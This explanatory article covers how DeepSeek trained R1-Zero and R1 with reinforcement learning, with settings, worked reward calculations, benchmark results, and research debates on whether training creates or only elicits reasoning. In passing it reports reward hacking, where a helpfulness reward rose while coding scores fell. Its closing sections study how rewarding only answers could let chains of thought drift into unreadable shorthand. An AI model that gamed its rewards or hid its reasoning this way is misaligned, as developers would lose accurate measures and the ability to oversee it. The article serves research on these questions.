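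The supplement gives an example of what worried DeepSeek. In one run with a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. Because the reward was for helpfulness, this is only indirect evidence about using models to judge mathematics. DeepSeek does not object to every use of a model as a judge. It found that a language model comparing a short answer with a known correct one was fairly robust against exploitation.

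### Settings

| Setting for R1-Zero | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000003 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.001 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 |
| Questions per step | 32 |
| Responses per question | 16 |
| Steps | 10,400 |
| Longest response allowed | 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 from step 8,200 |

The learning rate scales how far each update moves the weights. At a temperature of 1, the model draws tokens from its own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them.

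Each step used 512 responses, or about 5.3 million over the whole run. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them across 16 steps, and used each one once. By the last of those steps, the policy had been updated 15 times since generating the responses. GRPO's clipping is meant to limit how far the policy drifts from the version that generated them.

A KL weight of 0.001 is very small. In the idealised formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by $e^{1/0.001} = e^{1000}$, so the penalty would do almost nothing to keep the model giving wrong answers that the reference model favoured. It could also do little to preserve the base model's style, because DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, about 25 times in the run.

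### One problem in one training step

DeepSeek's supplement illustrates its mathematics tests with a competition problem. A positive integer $n$ is "$b$-eautiful" if it has exactly two digits in base $b$ and those digits add up to $\sqrt{n}$. For example, 81 is 13-eautiful, because it is written 63 in base 13 and $6 + 3 = 9$. The task is to find the smallest $b$ for which more than ten such integers exist. This problem was used for testing, not training, but the training questions had the same form.

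A good solution calls the digits $x$ and $y$ and their sum $s$. Then $n = xb + y$ and $n = s^2$, which gives

$$s(s-1) = x(b-1)$$

So $b-1$ must divide $s(s-1)$. Since $s$ and $s-1$ have no common factor, each prime power in $b-1$ must divide one or the other. If $b-1$ has $k$ different prime factors, that gives $2^k$ choices, and one of them fails because it makes the first digit zero. To get more than ten integers, we need $2^k - 1 > 10$, so $k$ must be at least 4. The smallest number with four different prime factors is $2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 7 = 210$, so $b = 211$.

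Suppose that the model makes its 16 attempts early in training, when it still sometimes forgets the tags, and that the program can find a boxed answer with or without them:

| Number of responses | Final answer | Tags in place | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 211 | yes | 2 | +1.69 |
| 1 | 211 | no | 1 | −0.11 |
| 10 | wrong | yes | 1 | −0.11 |
| 2 | wrong | no | 0 | −1.91 |

The mean reward is 1.06 and the standard deviation is 0.56. One of the three responses in the top row might have forgotten to exclude the choice that makes the first digit zero. It would then count 16 integers for $b = 211$ instead of 15, but it would still reach the right answer because both numbers are more than ten. Every token in that response would get +1.69, including the mistaken count. One of the ten wrong responses might have followed the whole argument correctly but forgotten to add the 1 at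 the end and boxed 210. Every token in it would get −0.11, even though its derivation is better than the flawed one in the top row.

Because the two rewards have equal weight, the correct answer without tags gets exactly the same advantage in this update as a wrong answer with them. This stops once all 16 responses have the tags, because the format reward then adds the same 1 to each, and subtracting the mean removes it. With four correct answers out of 16, the advantages are then +1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for wrong ones, as they would be with no format reward.

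Another of the wrong responses might have tested one base after another, starting from 2. It could reach the limit of 32,768 tokens long before it got to 211, and without a boxed answer it would earn no accuracy reward. Successful attempts are therefore more likely to contain the equation with $s(s-1)$, and the update makes that equation more probable even though it isn't part of any rule. The same calculation runs for the other 31 questions, and the optimizer uses all 512 responses to make one small change to the weights before the next step begins.

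### What R1-Zero scored

The *Nature* article on the model appeared on 17 September 2025. In it, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is the average over many attempts at each problem. When they took the most common answer among several attempts, the score was 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. (The figure's caption puts the number of attempts at 16, the supplement at 64.)

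The first version of DeepSeek's paper, from January 2025, gave 71.0% where the *Nature* article has 77.9%. The reason for the change is unclear. The score with voting is 86.7% in both versions, and the scores on MATH, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces didn't change either. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose by 2.5 points. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that DeepSeek repeated some tests on the same model.

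Scores on such a short exam vary from run to run. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated runs of one of DeepSeek's smaller models with scores that differ by more than 10 points. With one attempt at each of 30 problems, every problem is worth 3.3 points. But averaging 16 or 64 attempts removes most of this noise, and a gap of 7 points would then be surprisingly large for chance alone.

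R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. On MATH, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, it soon reached 90 to 95% accuracy on the three easiest levels and stayed there. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

A model can also score well on old competition problems because it has seen them. DeepSeek searched the pretraining data for passages that matched test questions and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, though it acknowledges that this search does not catch paraphrases. It also took training questions only from competitions before 2023. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it was held after training. The finished R1 solved 75% of its problems, compared with 79.8% on the 2024 exam. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, dropped from 39% to 22%. Either the 2025 problems were harder or V3 had benefited from familiar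 ones in 2024, and R1 did well in either case.

R1-Zero did poorly on many other tasks. It followed only 47% of the prompts in a test of checkable instructions. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

### How DeepSeek turned R1-Zero into R1

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages and tested the model after each. Guo and colleagues call the three intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. In the table, the instruction test is IFEval and the preference test is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares two models' replies.

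| Version | Last stage of training | AIME 2024 | Instructions | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on cold-start examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | First reinforcement learning stage | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning stage | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

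For the cold start, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on several thousand long chains of thought. These came from responses written by R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept those with the right answer and a readable layout, and annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it in the same style, with instructions to translate any mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question, and people checked the results.

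The aim was mainly to make a better product. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or no pronoun, while R1 writes "I" more often because DeepSeek thought users would find first-person reasoning more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the vivid style to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", does not treat it as a sign of human-like intelligence, and warns that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Phrases like "Hmm, let me break this down" in R1's reasoning come at least partly from these examples.

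Accuracy on the AIME fell by 19 points when the model adopted the new style, a drop that DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples.

**First reinforcement learning stage.** DeepSeek then trained the model with the same rule-based rewards as before, plus a reward for language consistency, which depends on how much of the chain of thought (CoT) is in the intended language. This is a CoT reward, but a program computes it by counting words, without assessing the content of the reasoning. The model regained most of its lost accuracy in this stage.

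**Rejection sampling and fine-tuning.** DeepSeek had the resulting model answer each of a large set of questions several times and kept only the correct responses, about 600,000 in all. When no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek instructed DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether both the reasoning and the conclusion agreed with a reference answer. DeepSeek also threw out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

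DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples on other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. It prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write reasoning for some of these, in short paragraphs and a conversational tone, starting from what the user might need. A greeting such as "hello" got no reasoning. DeepSeek then started again from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole collection. The mathematical samples made up almost half of the collection and averaged about 6,100 tokens.

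This stage used no reward, but the filters had a similar effect, because the model learned to imitate reasoning that had led to a correct answer and looked tidy.

The last stage of training was a second round of reinforcement learning, which ran for 1,700 steps on a mixture of reasoning questions and general requests. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning questions. For general requests, it used two reward models that it had trained on ranked responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It used these models only in the final 400 steps because training against them for longer makes reward hacking more likely.

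DeepSeek used the helpfulness model to score only the final summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning, and used the harmlessness model to score the whole response. The rewards for harmlessness and language consistency therefore depended directly on R1's chain of thought. The accuracy and helpfulness rewards could affect the chain of thought only through the text that followed it.

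The effects of the last stage fit this division. The preference score rose by 25 points and the AIME score by less than 2.

R1-Zero outscored R1 on some tests. It scored 88.1% to R1's 78.8% on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad problems, and 75.8% to 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. Making R1's reasoning readable may have reduced its ability somewhat, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell from these scores. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what human habits of thought permit.

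### Cost

R1-Zero's training took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 processors. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost at $202,000, or just under four cents per response. Creating the fine-tuning data cost $10,000 and training R1 cost another $82,000, bringing the total to $294,000. These figures exclude the pretraining of V3-Base and the earlier experiments on smaller models.

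DeepSeek's earlier work included a failed attempt to use Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program explores many continuations and a second network estimates how promising each one is. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, inspired the attempt. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train an estimator good enough for the language model to keep improving.

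Reinforcement learning also failed to meaningfully improve the AIME scores of small base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. These models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. DeepSeek concludes that the method needs a large model. But the method did improve Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which suggests that the kind of pretraining matters as well.

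### Distillation into smaller models

DeepSeek passed R1's abilities on to smaller models by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 samples it had collected for R1, and used no reinforcement learning. Even the smallest scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

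For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, DeepSeek compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples from R1's training data | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |

Copying R1 was far more effective than learning from rewards, and it took less compute. The distilled models learned R1's style of reasoning by imitation, not from a reward, so when they write "wait" and go back over a step, they are reproducing a pattern from R1's text. An experiment on one of these models can show how such reasoning behaves, but it gives only indirect evidence of what reinforcement learning does to a model not already trained on such reasoning.

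### Peer review and outside attempts

Independent reviewers examined the paper before *Nature* published it, apparently a first for a major language model. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to their comments by toning down descriptions that made the model sound human and adding technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. The published text still describes R1-Zero as having an "aha moment" during training.

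*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a critical commentary on the *Nature* article, faults the article for opaque disclosure of training data and for being difficult to reproduce. The supplement gives the number of questions in each category, their sources in general terms and several full examples, but nobody could rebuild the 26,000 mathematics questions from that description. The choice of questions is a substantial part of the training method, because the base model's success rate on each question determines what GRPO can learn from it.

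The *DAPO* experiments by Yu and colleagues confirm that teams other than DeepSeek can get large gains by rewarding final answers, although plain GRPO scored well below DeepSeek's result on the same Qwen model. Details such as clipping may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek's revised paper credits one of its researchers with a "large PPO clipping strategy" that improved GRPO, and Yu and colleagues independently found a looser upper clipping limit among their own changes.

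## Whether longer reasoning and self-checking are learned or only brought out

While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model's responses grew longer and it rechecked its own steps more often, although the reward measured neither. DeepSeek presents this as the model developing new strategies by itself. Other researchers found similar rechecking in base models and argue that training mostly makes it more common. If they are right, pretraining limits what this kind of training can achieve, whereas on DeepSeek's view more training could produce methods that the base model lacks.

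### How R1-Zero's reasoning changed

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the average response length rose steadily during training. Liu and colleagues compared the base model with R1-Zero on MATH questions and found that correct responses grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206. GRPO's length bias cannot fully explain these increases.

When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, accuracy and response length both jumped. The higher limit may explain this even if the model learned no new skill at that moment. Some responses that would have been cut off could now reach an answer, and training could start to reinforce long attempts that it had previously discouraged.

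To measure self-checking, DeepSeek counted ten words that three experts had picked as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "but", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training, but responses to MATH questions became about eight times as long. If the count is per response, these words made up about the same share of the text at the end as at the start, or a slightly smaller share. The comparison is rough because the two measurements may come from different questions.

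The word "wait" followed a different pattern. It hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Longer responses alone would not produce this pattern, but the increase roughly coincided with a higher length limit, which may have contributed.

DeepSeek calls this rise an "aha moment", after a passage that an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. The model squares both sides twice and gets

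$$x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$$

Later, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. Doubt is reasonable here because squaring can add false solutions. The quartic factors into $(x^2+x+1-a)(x^2-x-a)$ and has four real roots, of which only $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$ satisfies the original equation. But the lines that DeepSeek prints after the remark just square both sides again, and the extract ends before an answer, so it doesn't show whether the interruption helped.

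The finished R1 reasons in a more regular pattern. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) described this pattern in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* after reading the model's chains of thought, then used GPT-4o to label 400 of them and checked the labels. R1 first restates the problem. It then breaks the problem down and works through to a first answer, and this stage is usually the longest. Next, it goes through "reconstruction" cycles, which often open with "wait" or "alternatively", and in which it either questions an earlier step or tries another approach. Finally, it writes that it is confident and gives its answer. Chain length differs between kinds of task mainly because of the reconstruction cycles.

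Many of these cycles repeat earlier ones, a pattern Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. R1 gets the right total, 3, on its first pass, then checks several times whether "half that much" could mean something else. In a harder problem, about seating eight people at a round table, it finds the correct answer, 720, early, later gets 240 and then 480 by other methods, and is still comparing approaches in its twentieth cycle. Across MATH problems, the share of repeated five-word sequences rises with difficulty.

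Marjanović and colleagues warn that R1's patterns may come in large part from its fine-tuning examples. In a brief look at two newer models, they found that Alibaba's Qwen3 reasons much like R1, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has a very different pattern. Capable reasoning models therefore do not all develop R1's cycles.

### Two claims about where the reasoning comes from

Let $p_0(x)$ be the chance that the base model solves question $x$ with sound reasoning in one attempt, and let $p_1(x)$ be the same chance after training. The selection claim is that whenever $p_1(x)$ is high, $p_0(x)$ was already large enough for a feasible number of attempts to produce a correct solution, so training made rare reasoning common. The creation claim is that for some questions $p_1(x)$ is high even though $p_0(x)$ was too small for that.

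The word "feasible" is needed because a language model gives every token some probability, so $p_0(x)$ is almost never exactly zero. The claims differ only if we specify a number of attempts, such as a thousand.

The difference between learning a behavior and bringing it out is also smaller than it sounds. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisions, such as which method to try or whether to check a result, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million. If training raises each probability to 95%, the chance becomes $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Training only selected among decisions that were already common in the base model, but the base model would almost never have produced the complete solution.

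A group of 16 attempts at this question would almost never contain a correct answer to learn from. But on a question with only five such decisions, the base model succeeds once in 32 attempts, so 40% of groups contain at least one correct answer. Training on the easier question could therefore strengthen the decisions that the harder one needs, depending on how well the habits carry over between questions.

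### Self-checking before any reward

Liu and colleagues tested R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with the same template and found that it already questioned its own work at times. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." They also found self-reflection in nearly all the other base models they tested, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

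Liu and colleagues counted more strictly than DeepSeek. They left out "wait" and "try again" because these often appear where the model isn't rechecking anything, and searched for 15 more specific phrases such as "double-check" and "reconsider". Even these can appear without self-reflection. One response used "check again" as part of a procedure for trying one number after another. They therefore counted a response only if a language model also confirmed that it contained self-reflection. The favoured phrases differed between model families. Llama models tended to write "think again", while the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate". Liu and colleagues suspect that these differences come from the pretraining data.

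R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training made the habit more common. But the base model already reflected sometimes, which suggests that training did not create the habit. The finding does not show whether the base model's checks were as thorough or useful as R1-Zero's.

Some apparent gains in ability also come from a poor starting point. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model, averaged 7.9% on five tests with DeepSeek's template but 33.1% when it received the bare question. After reinforcement learning on suitable questions, it reached about 40% with or without a template. A researcher who started from the template would report a gain of 32 points, although the model could already do 25 points' worth of that without any training. With another template, Liu and colleagues got the best results by training on grade-school problems, which nearly doubled the model's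 score on much harder tests. Those problems can hardly have taught it competition mathematics. (DeepSeek-V3-Base is different, since DeepSeek's template helped it to answer questions.)

Pretraining also affected how much a weak model could gain. Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to three versions of Llama-3.2-3B:

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Average before | Average after |
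|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| After more pretraining on mathematical text | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| After still more, on questions joined to their answers | 0.1 | 20.7 |

The last version had the lowest score before reinforcement learning and the highest after it, so the starting score is a poor guide to what training can bring out.

### Adding the habits by hand

Finding a habit in the base model doesn't show that training depends on it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether it does by changing the base model. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is $(30-25+3)\times 4$. Success depends mostly on searching well and little on mathematical knowledge.

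They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in the same way for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama. Gandhi and colleagues then looked for four habits in the models' text:

- verification, which means checking a result
- backtracking, which means dropping an approach that fails
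- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, which means working back from the target

The Qwen base model showed all four more often than Llama did, and its improvement during training coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking.

Next, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that contained these habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. With this preparation, which they call priming, Llama's results matched or exceeded Qwen's. Priming with solutions that all reached wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they contained the habits. So Llama needed a way of searching rather than examples of correct solutions, and training could then reward the searches that succeeded.

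Extra length alone did not help. Gandhi and colleagues primed models with empty reasoning or with placeholder text as long as the real examples. Llama scored only about 30 to 35% after either kind of priming. Empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful habits.

Reinforcement learning strengthened only some of the habits that priming had added. When the priming examples contained all four habits, training increased backtracking and verification and reduced the other two. But when the examples combined backtracking with just one of the other two, that habit persisted. This suggests that whether a habit persists depends partly on which alternatives the model has.

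Priming teaches the habits through examples from the game itself, which could limit them to that game. So Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on general mathematical web text, filtered to contain more of these habits. After that, too, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.

This is strong evidence for selection because it comes from an intervention and includes controls for length and correctness. However, it covers only one game, small models and 250 steps. Llama might still have developed the habits by itself in a run as long as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps.

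### Why one attempt and many attempts give different results

The measure called pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing $n$ responses, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that $k$ of those responses, chosen at random, include a correct one.

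Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at large $k$. Take a test with 60 easier problems and 40 harder ones. The base model solves each easier problem in 30% of attempts and each harder one in 1%. The trained model solves the easier ones in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder ones. The table shows how many of the 100 problems each model solves on average:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
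|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 54 |
| 8 | 60 | 60 |
| 32 | 71 | 60 |
| 128 | 89 | 60 |

A user who wants one answer would choose the trained model, but the base model can solve more of the problems, given enough attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer. Training could cause this because the model rarely solves the harder problems and so has few successes to learn from, while learning from the easier ones still changes the weights it uses for both.

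Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model, with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO using only a reward for correct answers. On six mathematics tests, the trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts per problem.

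They saw the same crossing with the models from *DAPO* and from Liu and colleagues, although these trained models had started nearly 30% ahead. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation from a stronger model, however, could extend the range of problems that a model solved, presumably because the examples contained reasoning that the smaller model did not produce by itself.

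Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base model could already have written it. This argument is weaker than the one from the crossing curves, because a model can assign a fairly high probability to each token of a text and still almost never generate the whole text, as with the solution with 20 decisions.

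### Replies to the crossing curves

With many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck despite wrong reasoning, so Wen and colleagues (2025) object to the pass@k evidence and want to count an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). Base models vary their answers more than trained ones, so luck probably helps them more.

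Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These checks give no sign that the base model relied more on luck, but they cover very few competition problems. Yue and colleagues also report the same crossing in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

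*ProRL* (2025) argues that a short run may only sharpen abilities the model already has, while a much longer one has time to build on them. The example with 20 decisions shows how that could work. Some of the evidence for selection comes from short runs. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero. They limit their conclusion to current methods and call for more training and for tasks in which the model interacts with an environment. But their finding that pass@256 fell as training went on counts against this argument, since simply continuing such a run would presumably lower it further. A longer run would also have to differ in other ways, for example in its range of problems or in how it preserves variety.

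*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones. This is how a model could learn a solution that it would at first find only once in a million attempts.

To support the claim that reinforcement learning creates new reasoning abilities, researchers would have to find a trained model that uses sound reasoning to solve problems its base model fails to solve in thousands of attempts. The problems would have to be new, so that neither model could have memorised the answers.

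### Gains from rewards that contain no information

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, even a poor reward might improve a model's accuracy. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-Math models also improved when the reward depended only on format or was deliberately wrong.

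This is surprising because updates from a random reward should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much an update can change a token's probability. The upper limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so training favors what the model already tends to write. For Qwen, that includes solutions in the style of computer code, which correlate with high accuracy.

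Such a drift can raise accuracy without any information about which answers are right. Suppose a model's most common answer is correct on 60% of questions, but the model gives that answer only two thirds of the time. If training makes it give that answer every time, accuracy rises to 60%. A model whose most common answers are usually wrong would gain little or get worse. This fits the results for two other model families, Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo 2, which improved little or got worse.

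In experiments, training with a model's own majority vote as the answer key has brought both gains and losses. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 on the 2024 AIME. In another, covering three models, accuracy with one attempt stayed level or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

A competing explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards produced stable gains, and on the 2025 AIME the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* hypothesizes that these rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored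 answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training questions do not come from the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It attributes the effect of random rewards with clipping mainly to a change in entropy. But the critics found contamination in the tests, and clean training questions do not rule out memorised test answers. Gupta and Joshi also list a third explanation, in which the gains depend on a model's strength and can appear outside the Qwen family.

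*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. An intermediate version of OLMo 2 started at 20.5% accuracy on held-out problems. When each string of random tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy rose to as much as 68.5% after 500 steps. Without the instruction, the result was very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern.

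Neither the questions nor the rewards could have taught this model any mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from abilities it already had, perhaps including the habit of writing out its working when asked. The result also shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. But other experiments with uninformative rewards produced no gain. Gupta and Joshi list one in which reversing the reward on half of the questions stopped learning altogether. The outcome apparently depends on the model, the prompt and training details such as clipping.

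These results show that a gain in accuracy alone is not evidence of new reasoning. Correct rewards do better on clean tests, so the results do not show that correct rewards work in the same way. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from one family of fairly small models. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained anything larger than 32 billion parameters, so applying the selection claim to the largest current systems would be risky.

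### Whether longer reasoning and self-checking improve answers

Marjanović and colleagues had R1 write 50 chains of thought for each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME and sorted the chains for each problem by length. Across the whole set, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell, though this pattern was clearer for some problems than others. Comparing chains for the same problem matters because hard problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

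The same was true of multiplication. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with more than twelve. In between, reasoning chains of medium length did best. On three mathematics tests, correct chains were also shorter on average than wrong ones. Qwen3 and gpt-oss had a similar optimal range of lengths.

The drop in accuracy at great lengths does not prove that the extra text caused the errors, because a model that has taken a wrong approach may keep going when it has not found an answer. Marjanović and colleagues found cases of this, but also cases in which R1 reached the correct answer, rejected it during a check and ended with a different one.

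They tested the value of later reasoning more directly by stopping R1 early. On GSM8K, where its chains averaged 1,388 tokens, they cut off the reasoning at a fixed limit and made the model answer at once. They could remove nearly half of the tokens without losing much accuracy, so much of the later checking made no difference to the result on these easy problems. Harder problems may depend more on it.

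Liu and colleagues took MATH questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate. This comparison could understate the benefit of checking, since a model may be more likely to check its work when an attempt is going badly. It also covers only the finished model, and checking could have helped R1-Zero discover better solutions during training even if it no longer helps much afterwards.

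A model can also check its work without using the words that researchers count. Early in the Countdown training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it just tried one combination after another until one worked.

To check itself usefully, a model must both notice a mistake and repair it, and rewards can improve the repair. In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) gave a model two attempts at each MATH problem, with a program reporting whether the first had failed. They compared one reward for the whole sequence with separate rewards for each attempt, weighted by how likely later attempts were to succeed. With the weighted rewards, the model succeeded more often on the second attempt after failing the first. Because the program reported the failure, the experiment did not test whether the model could notice the mistake by itself.

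## Whether the reasoning stays readable

A chain of thought is readable, or legible, if someone who knows the subject can follow it from the text alone. Readable reasoning can still be false, like the line about "2 days in a day" that Uesato and colleagues found. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a valid step that some readers can't follow. A model reasoning in English scales a height by "the ratio of 相似 triangles", and a reader who doesn't know Chinese misses the most important word, which means "similar".

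Researchers do not agree on how to measure readability. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, list several definitions. Readable text may be text that a person can follow, text in which an AI judge finds no meaningless passages, or text that a weaker model can use to catch bad answers. The same text can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a person who reads only English might be stopped by the Chinese word 相似 ("similar") in an English sentence, but a small model trained on both languages would have no trouble with it.

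### The argument for drift

The argument that rewarding answers makes reasoning less readable has four premises:

1. The output reward does not depend on readability.
2. Many different texts lead to the same answer.
3. Some of the less readable texts are shorter or work better.
4. Nothing else in training keeps the model close to ordinary language.

If all four hold, training can move the model toward text that people cannot follow.

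The first premise is true when the reward depends only on the output, though developers often add something else to the reward, as DeepSeek did for R1. The second is hardly in dispute, but it implies only that the reasoning can drift, not in which direction. The third is empirical, and finding odd text in a trained model does not establish it. Training also makes a phrase more common when it merely accompanies a successful approach, so the odd text may be useless.

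The KL penalty is a possible objection to the fourth premise, because in theory it preserves the reference model's style wherever style does not affect the reward. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues tested this in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, with GRPO on competition mathematics, then measured how well the original model could predict the trained model's reasoning, token by token. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, the weight DeepSeek used, made no clear difference. A weight of 0.1 made the reasoning more predictable, but the share of problems the model solved within four attempts fell from 55.6% to 50.2%.

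Clipping did little to limit rare wording in R1's training either. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a clipping limit of 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage, so a token could become eleven times as probable before the limit applied.

Habits from pretraining are a stronger obstacle to drift. Training cannot reinforce a phrase that the model never writes, so drift has to start from something it already writes occasionally, such as a foreign word or an abbreviation. Jiao and colleagues found that even after ordinary GRPO, the trained model and the original placed 95.7% of their probability on the same tokens, averaged over all positions. A wholly new language is therefore unlikely to appear in a short run, though familiar words can change their meaning more easily.

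### A private shorthand

Suppose a model often writes "check whether both sides are even or odd", and once in a few hundred attempts writes "par?" (for "parity") instead. Both work equally well. If length does not affect the reward, training on average makes "par?" neither more nor less likely, so it stays rare or spreads by chance.
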